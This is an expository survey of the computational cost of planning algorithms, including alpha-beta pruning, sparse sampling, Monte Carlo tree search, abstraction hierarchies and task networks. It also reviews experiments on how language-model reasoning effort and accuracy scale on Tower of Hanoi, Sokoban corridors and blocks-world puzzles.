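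### Alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game, a planner must assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the planner. Minimax search examines all b^d positions at depth d and works backwards, taking the highest value on the planner's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same result while examining fewer positions. Suppose the planner knows that one move guarantees it a value of 4. If it then finds a reply to another move that limits it to 3, it can reject that move immediately, since the opponent's other replies can't make the move any better for the planner.

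Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, determined how much this saves if the planner always examines the best move first. To prove that a position has a certain value, the planner has to show two things:

- It can get at least that value. For this, it needs one good move on each of its own turns, but it has to check every reply on the opponent's turns. If d is even, that leads to b^(d/2) final positions.
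- It can't get more. For this, it has to check all its own moves, but it needs only one good reply to each. That also leads to b^(d/2) final positions.

One final position, where both sides play their best moves, belongs to both sets. The planner therefore has to examine

2 · b^(d/2) − 1

positions. If d is odd, one exponent rounds up and the other rounds down, so with three options and depth 3, the number is 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 out of 27.

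With 35 options per turn, as in chess, an exhaustive search of four turns covers 1.5 million positions. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning can search eight turns by examining 3 million. Unlike a heuristic in IDA*, it reduces the effective branching factor, from b to about √b. The saving depends on the order in which moves are searched, and the University of St Andrews' *Theoretical Results* notes that the worst order saves nothing. Real chess programs come close to the best case because they order their moves almost perfectly, according to Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*. They can do this by searching one turn deeper each round and starting with the moves that did best in the previous round.

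Alpha-beta pruning is of little help to an agent that books travel or repairs software, because the agent has no opponent whose replies could rule out a plan.

### Sampling outcomes instead of listing states

When actions have uncertain outcomes, value iteration has to process every state, and each extra fact can double the number of states. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) showed that a planner can choose a near-optimal action without listing the states. The planner needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the cost and a randomly drawn next state.

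To estimate the value of a state with d steps left, the planner runs the simulator w times for each action. It estimates the value of every resulting state in the same way with d − 1 steps left, and counts the value as zero when no steps are left. The estimated cost of an action is then

cost(s, a) + α · (average estimated value of the w next states)

where α is the discount factor. The planner takes the action with the lowest estimate, carries it out, and starts again from the state it actually reaches.

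If the planner draws w samples for each of b actions and looks d steps ahead, the first step requires b·w simulator calls, the second (b·w)², and so on, so the total is roughly (b·w)^d. This total doesn't depend on the number of states, for the same reason that an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the size of the country. With ten actions, five samples per action and three steps, the planner makes about 128,000 calls whether the problem has a thousand states or 2^1000.

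A huge state space therefore doesn't by itself make planning infeasible. But the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with planning depth, and Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any planner whose only access to the problem is such a simulator. At α = 0.9, costs more than 44 steps away make up less than 1% of the largest possible total. Looking 44 steps ahead with ten actions and five samples would take about 10^75 calls. If the problem had only 1,000 states and two outcomes per action, value iteration could look equally far ahead by processing 880,000 outcomes. So sampling is better for large state spaces and short plans, while value iteration is better for small state spaces and long plans.

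This is compatible with the hardness results for planning with lists of facts. Bylander's hardest problems can require exponentially long plans, and a sampling planner can't look far enough ahead to find such plans. Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound is for computing accurate values in every state, while sparse sampling estimates values only for states the agent might soon reach.

Five samples is also a small number. If a quick patch works one time in five, there is a 33% chance that none of the five samples shows it working. Halving the random error of an average takes four times as many samples. Because the number of samples per action, w, is multiplied in at every step, quadrupling it over three steps takes 64 times as many tokens. For an agent with 5 million tokens that uses 100 on each simulated outcome, taking five samples per action reduces the planning depth from 4.7 steps to 2.8.

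The agent also needs a simulator. A coding agent can copy a project, try a change in the copy and then discard the copy. An agent can't test an email to a customer this way. It could use a language model to predict the customer's reply, but more samples wouldn't correct a systematic error in the predictions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends the same effort on every action, including obviously bad ones. Monte Carlo tree search spends more on the actions that have done well so far. It builds a tree of states by repeating four steps:

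1. Selection: starting from the current state, choose actions within the existing tree until reaching a state with an untried action.
2. Expansion: try that action and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation: continue from there with quick, often random, actions until the task ends or the planner reaches a step limit.
4. Backup: add the result to the average of every action chosen along the way.

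When the budget runs out, the planner usually takes the action it has tried most often. It can therefore stop at any time, which suits an agent whose planning time isn't known in advance.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) proposed in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*. It chooses the action with the highest value of

average result + c · √( ln N / n )

where N is the number of times the planner has visited the state, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose c = 1 and the planner has visited a state 100 times. It tried action A 60 times with an average of 0.6, B 30 times with 0.5, and C 10 times with 0.4. The scores are 0.88, 0.89 and 1.08, so it tries C again, although C has the worst average. If the average stays at 0.4, the planner switches to B after ten more tries.

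Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong action approaches zero as the number of simulations grows, but this can take extremely long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives the example of a tree in which the planner can stop or continue at each level. With ten levels, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at the second gives 0.8, and so on, but continuing to the end gives 1.

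At every level, continuing looks worse than stopping until the planner has found the reward at the end. UCT tries the worse-looking action only about ln N times in N visits. The second level therefore gets about ln N visits, the third about ln(ln N), and each further level about the logarithm of the previous level's visits. Leaving out constant factors, UCT needs about 15 simulations to get two levels down, 3.8 million to get three, and a number with more than a million digits to get four. The constants delay this growth but don't stop it. Exhaustive search would find the reward after checking 11 endings.

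Real tasks are rarely this misleading, but milder cases are common. If a programmer has to restructure four files before the tests pass again, each of the first three changes makes the test results worse, so a planner that scores changes by those results will mostly explore small patches instead.

### Networks that narrow and shorten the tree

AlphaZero replaces the random simulations with a neural network that gives two outputs for each position. The policy output assigns each move a probability, P, of being the one that search would choose. The value output estimates how the game will end. The selection rule becomes

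average value + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

The policy narrows the tree because moves with a low P get few visits, and the value estimate shortens it because the planner can evaluate a position without playing the game to the end. With 1,000 evaluations and 35 moves per turn, an exhaustive search covers about two turns of an 80-turn chess game. If the policy reduces the serious candidates to three per turn, the same budget covers more than six turns.

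Such networks still play much better with search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move with the highest P. Braun's much smaller chess network was also far weaker without search. More training can replace some of the search, as Jones measured in Hex.

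The computation a guided search requires is the number of nodes it examines multiplied by the computation per node, so examining fewer nodes doesn't necessarily reduce the total. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish. Each of AlphaZero's evaluations required far more arithmetic than Stockfish's.

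The same trade-off applies to an agent whose language model proposes actions and judges the results. With a budget of 5 million tokens and 100 tokens per expansion, the agent can plan 4.7 steps ahead if it considers ten options per step, or 9.8 if it considers only three. If choosing the three options carefully takes 1,000 tokens per expansion, it can still plan 7.8 steps ahead. The extra tokens for judging are worthwhile here because they reduce the branching factor, which affects depth much more than the number of tokens per expansion does.

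However, the planner may never examine a good action if the policy assigns it a low probability. Suppose c = 1 and an untried move starts with a value 0.1 below that of the current favourite, which already has almost all the visits. The planner tries the move once P·√N exceeds about 0.1. If P is 10%, this happens almost immediately, but if P is 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 visits. A hundredfold drop in P can therefore delay the first try by a factor of up to ten thousand. The policy is most likely to assign good moves such low probabilities in situations unlike those in training.

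### Cost formulas

In the table, a is the number of actions that the policy leaves as serious candidates at each step. The last column gives the assumption likely to fail first when a deployed agent uses the algorithm.

| Algorithm | Approximate cost | What drives the cost | Assumption that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Up to b^(d − m) expansions, fewer if many paths lead to the same states | Plan length and number of near-optimal plans | All generated states fit in memory |
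| IDA* | b^(d − m) · b/(b − 1) expansions | Plan length and repeated states | Few paths lead to the same state |
| Alpha-beta | 2 · b^(d/2) positions at best, b^d at worst | Depth and move order | The agent has an opponent who moves in turn |
| Sparse sampling | (b·w)^d simulator calls | Depth and samples per action | The agent can simulate any action from any state |
| Monte Carlo tree search with UCT | Any number of simulations; in the worst case, far more than exhaustive search | How misleading the early results are | Good plans look promising from the first steps |
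| Tree search with a policy and value network | a^d evaluations, each costing one run of the network | Quality of the policy and size of the network | The task resembles those in training |

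## Planning with subgoals and abstract states

Even with a good heuristic, each further action in a plan usually multiplies the work of finding it. An agent can avoid much of this work by planning a few large steps first and filling in the details later. Suppose a plan has 50 steps with three choices at each, which gives 3^50 or about 7 × 10^23 possible paths. If the agent already knows ten intermediate states, or subgoals, that the plan should pass through, five steps apart, it only has to search from each one to the next, which takes 10 × 3^5 = 2,430 paths.

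If the agent also has to choose the subgoals, and there are three candidates at each point, it has at most 3^10 = 59,049 sequences to compare. At 100 tokens per path or sequence, the detailed search takes 243,000 tokens and choosing the subgoals takes 5.9 million. The total, about 6.1 million, exceeds the budget of 5 million tokens a day used earlier, but searching all the paths would take about 7 × 10^25 tokens.

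Most of this saving depends on judging a sequence of subgoals without working out its details. If the agent had to plan every link between candidates before comparing them, it would have to search 88,572 links with 243 paths each. That would take 2.2 billion tokens, more than a year of the same budget.

### Conditions for the savings

Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) analyses subgoals, macro-operators and abstraction as ways to reduce search. Subgoals save the most when they are independent, meaning that the actions for one don't affect any other. Each subgoal then involves fewer actions and fewer steps than the whole task, so both the branching factor and the depth fall. A task with six actions and ten steps has about 60 million paths, but if it splits into two independent halves with three actions and five steps each, there are 486 in total.

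Often the subgoals affect each other, but the agent can achieve them in some order without undoing any. This fails in Rubik's Cube. Korf (1985) observed that all known methods for the 2×2×2 cube temporarily break subgoals they have already achieved. He proposed learning macro-operators, fixed sequences of actions that the planner treats as one. A macro for the cube may disturb finished pieces as long as it restores them by the end. Learning all the macros takes about as much work as solving one instance without them, and afterwards the planner can solve new instances without searching.

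The method works only for problems with a suitable structure, and *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* shows that checking for this structure is PSPACE-complete. Macros also increase the branching factor when a planner uses them alongside ordinary actions. With three actions, a ten-step search covers 59,049 paths. Adding a macro that replaces five of the steps reduces this to 4^6 = 4,096, but adding a useless one raises it to 4^10, or about a million.

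Planning with abstraction means ignoring some details of the problem at first. ABSTRIPS, a planner from 1974, left out the less critical preconditions of actions. It found a plan that satisfied the rest, then inserted actions to satisfy those it had ignored. Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) shows that this can reduce the amount of search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan.

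Take a plan of n actions with b options at each. With one abstract level, the planner can first find √n large steps and then expand each into √n actions, which takes about

(√n + 1) · b^√n

paths. With many levels, where each large step expands into k smaller ones, the total is

b^k · (n − 1) / (k − 1)

For a plan of 64 actions with three options at each step, searching without abstraction covers about 3 × 10^30 paths. One abstract level reduces this to 59,049, and six levels with k = 2 reduce it to 567.

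Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, list Knoblock's assumptions for the linear result:

- The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the plan's length.
- Each level divides the steps above it by the same factor, k.
- All subproblems are the same size.
- The final plan is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest one.
- The planner never has to revise an abstract plan or another subproblem's solution.

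The Tower of Hanoi meets all five if the planner starts with the largest disk and adds one smaller disk at each level. When Montgomery and Durfee ran it, planning time grew linearly with the length of the plan. When separate agents solved the subproblems, elapsed time grew only logarithmically, but the messages between them made total computing time higher than for a single agent. An agent that hands out subproblems therefore gets its plan sooner but doesn't save tokens.

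The comparison with b^d also overstates the benefit of abstraction, because few planners would search all those paths. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* reports that the benefit depends largely on how much of the space the planner would otherwise have explored. The benefit was exponential compared with breadth-first search and smaller compared with depth-first search.

### Options and task networks

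Fixed sequences of actions work badly when outcomes are uncertain. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) therefore defines a large step as an option, which has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For a coding agent, "fix the failing tests" could be an option. The agent can start it whenever a test fails, then edits the code and reruns the tests until they all pass or it has made 20 attempts.

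To plan with options, the agent needs to know each one's expected cost, where it is likely to end and how long it takes. Bellman's equation then becomes

V(s) = min over options o of [ cost(s, o) + Σ α^j · P(s′, j | s, o) · V(s′) ]

where j is the number of steps the option takes and the sum runs over all end states and durations. In value iteration, each sweep now looks one option ahead instead of one action. If options last five steps, the planner can look 50 steps ahead in ten sweeps.

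A planner that keeps the ordinary actions alongside options can still find the best policy. Using only options reduces the work in each sweep but may exclude that policy. The agent can also abandon an option before it finishes. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that switching whenever another option has a higher expected value never makes the result worse, provided the values are correct.

Task networks describe a large task by the smaller tasks it can be broken into. Each way of breaking it down is called a method. For example, one method for "arrange a business trip" is to book a flight, book a hotel and register for a conference. Further methods break those tasks down until only actions remain. Suppose a task has three methods, each with four subtasks, and each subtask has three methods of its own. There are then 3 × 3^4 = 243 complete plans, but if the subtasks don't affect each other,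 there are only 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 choices to check.

The general problem is much harder than this example. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1996), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, proved that no program can decide in every case whether a task network has a plan, even when the world has finitely many states. This is because tasks can contain copies of themselves while their steps mix with those of other tasks. The list of unfinished tasks can then grow without limit, so the finite number of world states no longer bounds the search.

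Restrictions on the methods make the problem decidable. If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order and the facts contain no variables, exponential time is enough to solve it. If each method also has at most one subtask that needs breaking down further, and that subtask comes last, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning with ordinary actions. Nonrecursive methods also avoid the undecidable cases. Task networks save computation mainly because their methods exclude most bad plans in advance.

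### When the planner has to go back

An abstract plan may have no detailed version. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) define a property that rules this out for solvable problems, so the planner can turn every abstract plan into a detailed one without revising the abstract plan. Many problems lack this property, but the paper gives conditions that guarantee it and that a program can check in polynomial time.

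Bacchus and Yang use the example of a robot that moves between rooms and opens and closes doors. Suppose it has to reach the next room, either directly through one door or through a corridor with a door at each end. The abstract planner ignores whether doors are open, so it chooses the direct route, even though that door is locked and the robot has no key.

Suppose the robot has three possible actions at each point, and the planner gives up on a subproblem after searching five steps ahead. It tries 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sequences before it abandons the direct route. It then chooses the corridor, which has two doors. Each door takes two actions, opening it and going through, so the planner finds a way through each within 3 + 9 = 12 sequences, or 24 for both. In total, it tries up to 387 sequences. Without abstraction, it would have found the same four-action plan within 120.

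A planner that stopped after two steps would have had to check at most 36 sequences. But it would also have rejected a direct route that needed a third step, such as picking up a key from the table.

The 50-step plan is still feasible with some backtracking. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of reaching each subgoal from the one before, and it starts over with a new abstract plan after every failure. If a failed search covers as many paths as a successful one, the agent searches about 4,500 paths on average instead of 2,430. If the chance of reaching each subgoal is 50%, it searches about 500,000 paths, which would take 50 million tokens.

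*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Bacchus and Yang) analyses this for hierarchies with several levels. Let p be the probability that the planner can refine a plan to the next level, and B the number of possible refinements. When p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack. When p is below 1/B, most bad plans fail within a level or two, so rejecting them takes little work. When p is between 1/B and 1, the number of bad plans grows by a factor of pB per level. With B = 10 and p = 0.5, a bad plan leads to five more at the next level and 625 after four levels.

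Search is therefore hardest when abstract plans are plausible but often wrong. Search below 1/B takes little computation, but this rarely helps in practice because abstract plans usually have many possible refinements. Bacchus and Yang also find that it is usually better to put the details most likely to cause failure at the higher levels. For example, an agent planning a trip should check for a seat on the only suitable flight before it compares hotels.

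Interactions between subproblems can add even more computation. Two separate five-step searches with three options at each step cover 486 paths in total. If the planner has to solve the two subproblems together, it may have to search ten steps, or 59,049 paths.

### When abstraction makes plans exponentially longer

In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Backstrom and Jonsson (1995) prove that a hierarchy can make planning much less efficient even when every abstract plan has a detailed version. Their construction amounts to a row of switches. With four switches, the agent can flip the first two at any time. It can flip the third only when the first two are both on, and the fourth only when they are both off. All four switches are off at the start, and the goal is to have the third and fourth on.

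The agent should turn on the fourth switch while the first two are still off, then turn on the first, second and third, for a total of four actions. If its hierarchy puts the third switch first, it needs six actions, because it turns on the first two and then the third, and has to turn the first two off again before it can turn on the fourth.

Longer rows repeat the pattern, with each pair of switches depending on the pair before. The good hierarchy gives a plan of n actions for n switches. The bad one makes the agent set up and undo each earlier pair again and again, so its plan has

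2^(n/2 + 1) − 2

actions. With 40 switches, that is 40 actions against about 2.1 million.

Two programs that generate hierarchies automatically, ALPINE and Highpoint, can't distinguish the good hierarchy from the bad one. Highpoint estimates how often abstract plans can be refined, but here they can always be refined, whichever hierarchy it considers. Backstrom and Jonsson also prove that choosing the best of the hierarchies ALPINE allows is NP-hard. Without any hierarchy, a planner using a simple standard heuristic solves the switch problem in polynomial time. So an agent that follows its list of subgoals rigidly can do much worse than one that plans the whole task at once.

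### Where good subgoals come from

For a long time, designers supplied most of the subgoals and abstract states. *Automatic Abstraction in Planning* (Christensen, 1991) describes how users of NOAH, a 1970s planner, and its successors had to write the large steps themselves. ABSTRIPS chose its levels partly automatically, but the user still had to say roughly which preconditions mattered most. These planners' later searches took little computation because a person had already worked out how to break down tasks of that kind.

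Planners can also draw on past experience. STRIPS, the planner on which ABSTRIPS was based, saved successful plans and replaced the specific objects in them with variables, so that a plan for moving one box could serve for others. It first had to run a full search to find each plan. ALPINE (Knoblock, 1994) instead derives abstractions for each problem from the descriptions of the actions. This takes little computation and substantially reduced search in Knoblock's experiments, but it can't rule out the bad hierarchies that Backstrom and Jonsson describe.

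Many standard planning problems have subgoals that are easy to find. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* measures a problem's difficulty by its width, roughly the number of facts the planner has to track together. Their search discards any state that doesn't contain a new combination of that many facts. With 100 facts there are up to 2^100 states, but at width 2 the search keeps only about 5,000. Many benchmark problems have a small width if the goal is a single fact. For goals with several facts, the same search can also find an order in which to achieve them.

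Finding reusable subgoals makes sense if the agent will use them often enough. In the 50-step example, knowing the subgoals saves 5.9 million tokens per task. If finding subgoals that work for a family of such tasks takes 100 million tokens, the agent will have saved more than that after 17 tasks.

A language model can often propose subgoals in a few hundred tokens, because it has learned from text how people break down similar tasks. The developer paid for that training, and the cost is spread across all the model's users. The agent may be unable to carry out the proposed subgoals, so p still matters, and it is probably lowest for tasks unlike those in the training data.

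### Planners and executors

Some language-model agents divide the work between a planner, which writes the subgoals, and an executor, which chooses the actions for each subgoal. The two can be separate models or one model with different instructions. If the executor starts each subgoal with a fresh context, the agent processes less of its history again.

The 30-turn agent described earlier processed 900,000 input tokens. If it splits the same work into six subtasks of five turns and starts each with the original 1,000-token description, the executor processes 150,000. A planner that reads a short report after each subtask might add 15,000. But if the executor needs two extra turns per subtask to rediscover earlier findings, its input rises to 294,000 tokens. That is still less than 900,000, but most of the tokens saved would have been cheap cached text, and the executor's output rises from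 15,000 tokens to 21,000.

In *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the planner writes all the tool calls in advance and leaves placeholders for results it hasn't seen. The paper reports that on questions requiring facts from several Wikipedia articles, this method used a fifth as many tokens as an agent that reasons after every result, with 4% higher accuracy. It suits lookups whose order is predictable, but a coding agent often can't choose its second edit until it has seen what the first one did.

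*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a separate planner for tasks on websites. Without a planner, the trained executor completed about 37% of 165 tasks. With an untrained planner it completed about 24%, possibly because many of the plans didn't fit the websites. Training the planner on a large set of synthetic plans raised the rate to 44%. The rate reached 54% when the planner revised its plan after every action, and 58% when both models also wrote out their reasoning.

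Letting the planner revise its plan produced the largest single gain after training, but it requires a planner call for every action, which at least doubles the number of model calls per step. An agent could avoid many of these calls by replanning only at intervals, as the best agents in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments did.

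## How language models' reasoning effort grows with the size of a planning problem

The estimates so far treat a language model as a planner that writes out one node expansion after another. If reasoning models solved puzzles that way, their token counts would grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The experiments below test this by giving models larger and larger versions of the same puzzle. Token counts grow roughly in proportion to the plan's length as long as the model succeeds. Once the puzzle is too large, accuracy collapses, and the token count may rise or fall.

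### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They report in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models at first wrote more tokens as the puzzles grew. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the models wrote fewer tokens, although they hadn't reached their token limit. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, note that accuracy collapsed even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. If models stop early on problems they can't solve, a larger token budget won't help them.

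Lawsen (2025) raised two objections in a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The first is that Tower of Hanoi solutions can be too long to write out. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. A model that explains the rule instead of listing the moves uses few tokens, but a grader that checks every move marks it wrong. The second is that some cases of a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat have no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the models could not have succeeded.

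Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models succeeded on solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still made mistakes at around eight disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, so the output limit can't explain those failures.

### Corridors with a single box

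*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found no drop in effort on a different puzzle. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* reduces the game to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The player only has to keep moving in one direction until the box reaches the goal. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the models had to list every move without using tools.

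Below 50 squares, the number of tokens rose almost linearly with length:

| Model | Extra tokens per square, correct answers | Extra tokens per square, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 55 |

The data are noisy. Length explains 35% to 62% of the variation in tokens among correct answers and at most 25% among wrong ones.

These corridors don't require exponential search, so this result doesn't show that reasoning models can avoid it in planning problems that do. Because the player can never get past the box, a corridor of n squares has at most n(n − 1)/2 arrangements of player and box, which is 300 for 25 squares, 1,225 for 50 and 4,950 for 100. The usual estimate b^d, with two directions and 98 moves, would give about 3 × 10^29 sequences, but almost all of them go back and forth over the same squares. Breadth-first search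 would solve the longest corridor in a few milliseconds.

The token counts indicate that the models weren't searching. Going from 25 to 50 squares quadruples the number of states. A model that spent 100 tokens on each state would need up to 92,500 more tokens, but correct answers took only about 750 to 1,300 more. That is roughly the increase expected if the model counts the squares and writes out the moves.

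Counting also caused the models' errors. Accuracy dropped once the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models have a small chance of miscounting at every square. If that chance is 2.5%, a model would get 53% of 25-square corridors right, 28% of 50-square ones and 8% of 100-square ones. GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares, and Monti and colleagues suspect that it had memorized something similar.

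In the longer corridors, failing runs often repeated the same move or thought until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. At 51 tokens per square, even 100 squares should add only about 5,100 tokens. A failed run's token count is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the puzzle needs, because a higher limit would only have given the model more room to repeat itself.

Ordinary Sokoban, with several boxes that can block one another, is PSPACE-complete. Monti and colleagues cite an earlier finding that OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% to 12% of such puzzles on its own.

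### Towers of blocks

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on much longer plans and compared it with LAMA, a classical planner that tries to find some valid plan quickly and doesn't guarantee the shortest one. Each problem has towers of numbered blocks, and the goal is to build a new tower from certain blocks buried in them.

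| What grows | Problems | Solved by Gemini | With the shortest plan | Solved by LAMA in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower height, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini failed on most of the problems, but when it did find a plan, the plan was usually as short as possible. Its longest correct plan for a problem with a single goal block had 619 actions. LAMA's plans grew much longer than necessary before it stopped finding any. With 24 towers and a goal block in each, for example, LAMA's plan had 284 actions, while Gemini's had 188, the minimum.

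Gemini's successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan. A plan of 22 actions therefore takes about 1,000 tokens and one of 766 takes about 36,000. Again the growth is linear, and again the structure of the puzzle explains why. When each goal block is in a different tower, the agent can move every block above them to the table and then build the new tower. Each block takes two actions to move, so the shortest plan has

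2 · (number of blocks above goal blocks) + 2 · (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. In the smallest of the problems where everything grows together, seven blocks lie on one goal block and three on the other, which gives 20 + 2 = 22. None of these problems has the deadlocks that make the blocks world hard in Gupta and Nau's analysis. A short program could solve them all.

When each tower has two goal blocks, the agent can save actions by moving some of them straight to the new tower. Gemini usually didn't do this, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Unlike Gemini, LAMA found the shortest plan at eight and ten towers.

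At 35 tokens per second, Gemini would need about 17 minutes to write 36,000 tokens, while LAMA had one minute, so LAMA's failures don't show that Gemini is the more efficient planner. Helmert and Röger also found that even a nearly perfect heuristic saves A* little work on problems like these towers. If ten towers each have five blocks to remove, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, possible combinations of blocks removed so far, and every one lies on a shortest plan. Gemini avoids searching through these combinations by dealing with one tower at a time.

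### Simulation or a mental map

Bohnet and colleagues consider two explanations for how Gemini does this. The first is that it simulates the procedure in its reasoning tokens. The problem lists the blocks' positions in random order, so the model has to look up which block is on top of the goal block, then which is on top of that one, and so on. The reasoning summaries Google provides list the blocks this way.

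The second is that the model builds a kind of map while it reads the problem. Blocks in the same tower would end up close together in its internal representation, so the model could find the whole tower almost at once. Earlier research had observed such maps only when a model learned the connections through training, not from a prompt.

Bohnet and colleagues think the linear growth in tokens strongly supports simulation. But a model with a perfect map would still have to write out its plan, and the published summary includes a draft of it. Drafting and checking a plan takes tokens in proportion to its length, however the model found the blocks. Two other experiments would separate the explanations better:

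- Ask only which block is at the top of a goal block's tower. The answer is equally short for every height, so a model that simulates should need more tokens for taller towers, while a model with a map shouldn't.
- Limit the reasoning to a few tokens. A model that simulates should then fail on tall towers.

Researchers could also look for the map directly, but this requires access to the model's internal activations, which outsiders don't have for Gemini. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of smaller open models to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50%. So the activations can contain information about a plan that doesn't appear in the text, though this doesn't show that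 the information takes the form of a map.

Huang and colleagues also found that reasoning tokens help with some parts of planning much more than others. They tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Longer reasoning and larger models improved answers about whether an action is possible now and what it would change. They hardly improved answers about what any sequence of actions could achieve, or what every successful plan must pass through, which require considering many lines of action. The researchers also had eight models keep files of states they had visited and dead ends they had found, as a search program would. For seven of the models, this worked no better overall than ordinary chain of thought.

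### How many steps a model can get right

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that reasoning models can take only a limited number of consecutive exact steps. In their main puzzle, the model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items in a given order by swapping neighbours. No search is necessary, because swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order always leads to a shortest solution, but the model has to keep track of the order after each swap. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30 and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the point at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 to 31 swaps.

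Guo and colleagues explain this with an error rate that rises as the reasoning gets longer. For GPT-4o, they estimate that the chance of an error at step i is 0.02 + 0.001i. The chance of getting d steps right is then at most

exp( −0.02d − 0.0005 · d(d + 1) )

This gives a 50% chance of success at 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the chance would be 50% at about 35 steps. For a 95% chance of success, the limit is about two steps.

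The formula is based on the idea that a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, has to find the current state among everything it has written. As it writes more, its attention spreads over more tokens and it retrieves the state less reliably. This mechanism is plausible, but Guo and colleagues didn't derive the numbers from it. They proved a limit on how much information attention can carry, which for a model like GPT-4o would allow about 2^18,425 different states. A row of 16 items has only about 2^44 orders, so the limit has no effect on the puzzle. They therefore fitted the error rate to the measured accuracy. The spread of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they didn't measure the other cause they propose.

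The formula also describes reasoning without any errors. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better.

Guo and colleagues argue that training can't remove the limit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, and its accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Asking models to reason for longer added about one point. One small model and one training set are weak evidence for a limit on all transformers, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

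In a doctoral thesis also titled *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of training can move the limit. Guo assumes that errors in two parts of the attention mechanism are almost independent, that each layer amplifies errors by the same factor, and that some smaller terms are negligible. Even under these assumptions, the argument gives only an upper bound, which rises in proportion to the number of layers, while the measured limit rises much more slowly. The thesis and the joint paper also fit different formulas to different tasks. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the thesis predicts a limit of 27 steps, while the joint paper's formula gives 20.

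Gemini's 619-action plan is far beyond either figure. At GPT-4o's estimated error rates, the chance of writing such a plan without an error would be about 10^−89. Gemini 3 Pro is newer and probably makes fewer errors, and its task is also easier. Every step in the swapping puzzle depends on all the earlier ones, whereas with the towers the model can look up the original order of the blocks in the prompt at any time and only has to keep track of how far it has got.

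Less regular block problems are much harder. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an older Qwen model on randomly arranged stacks. With 30 blocks, each model produced valid plans at most 20% of the time when it wrote the plans itself.

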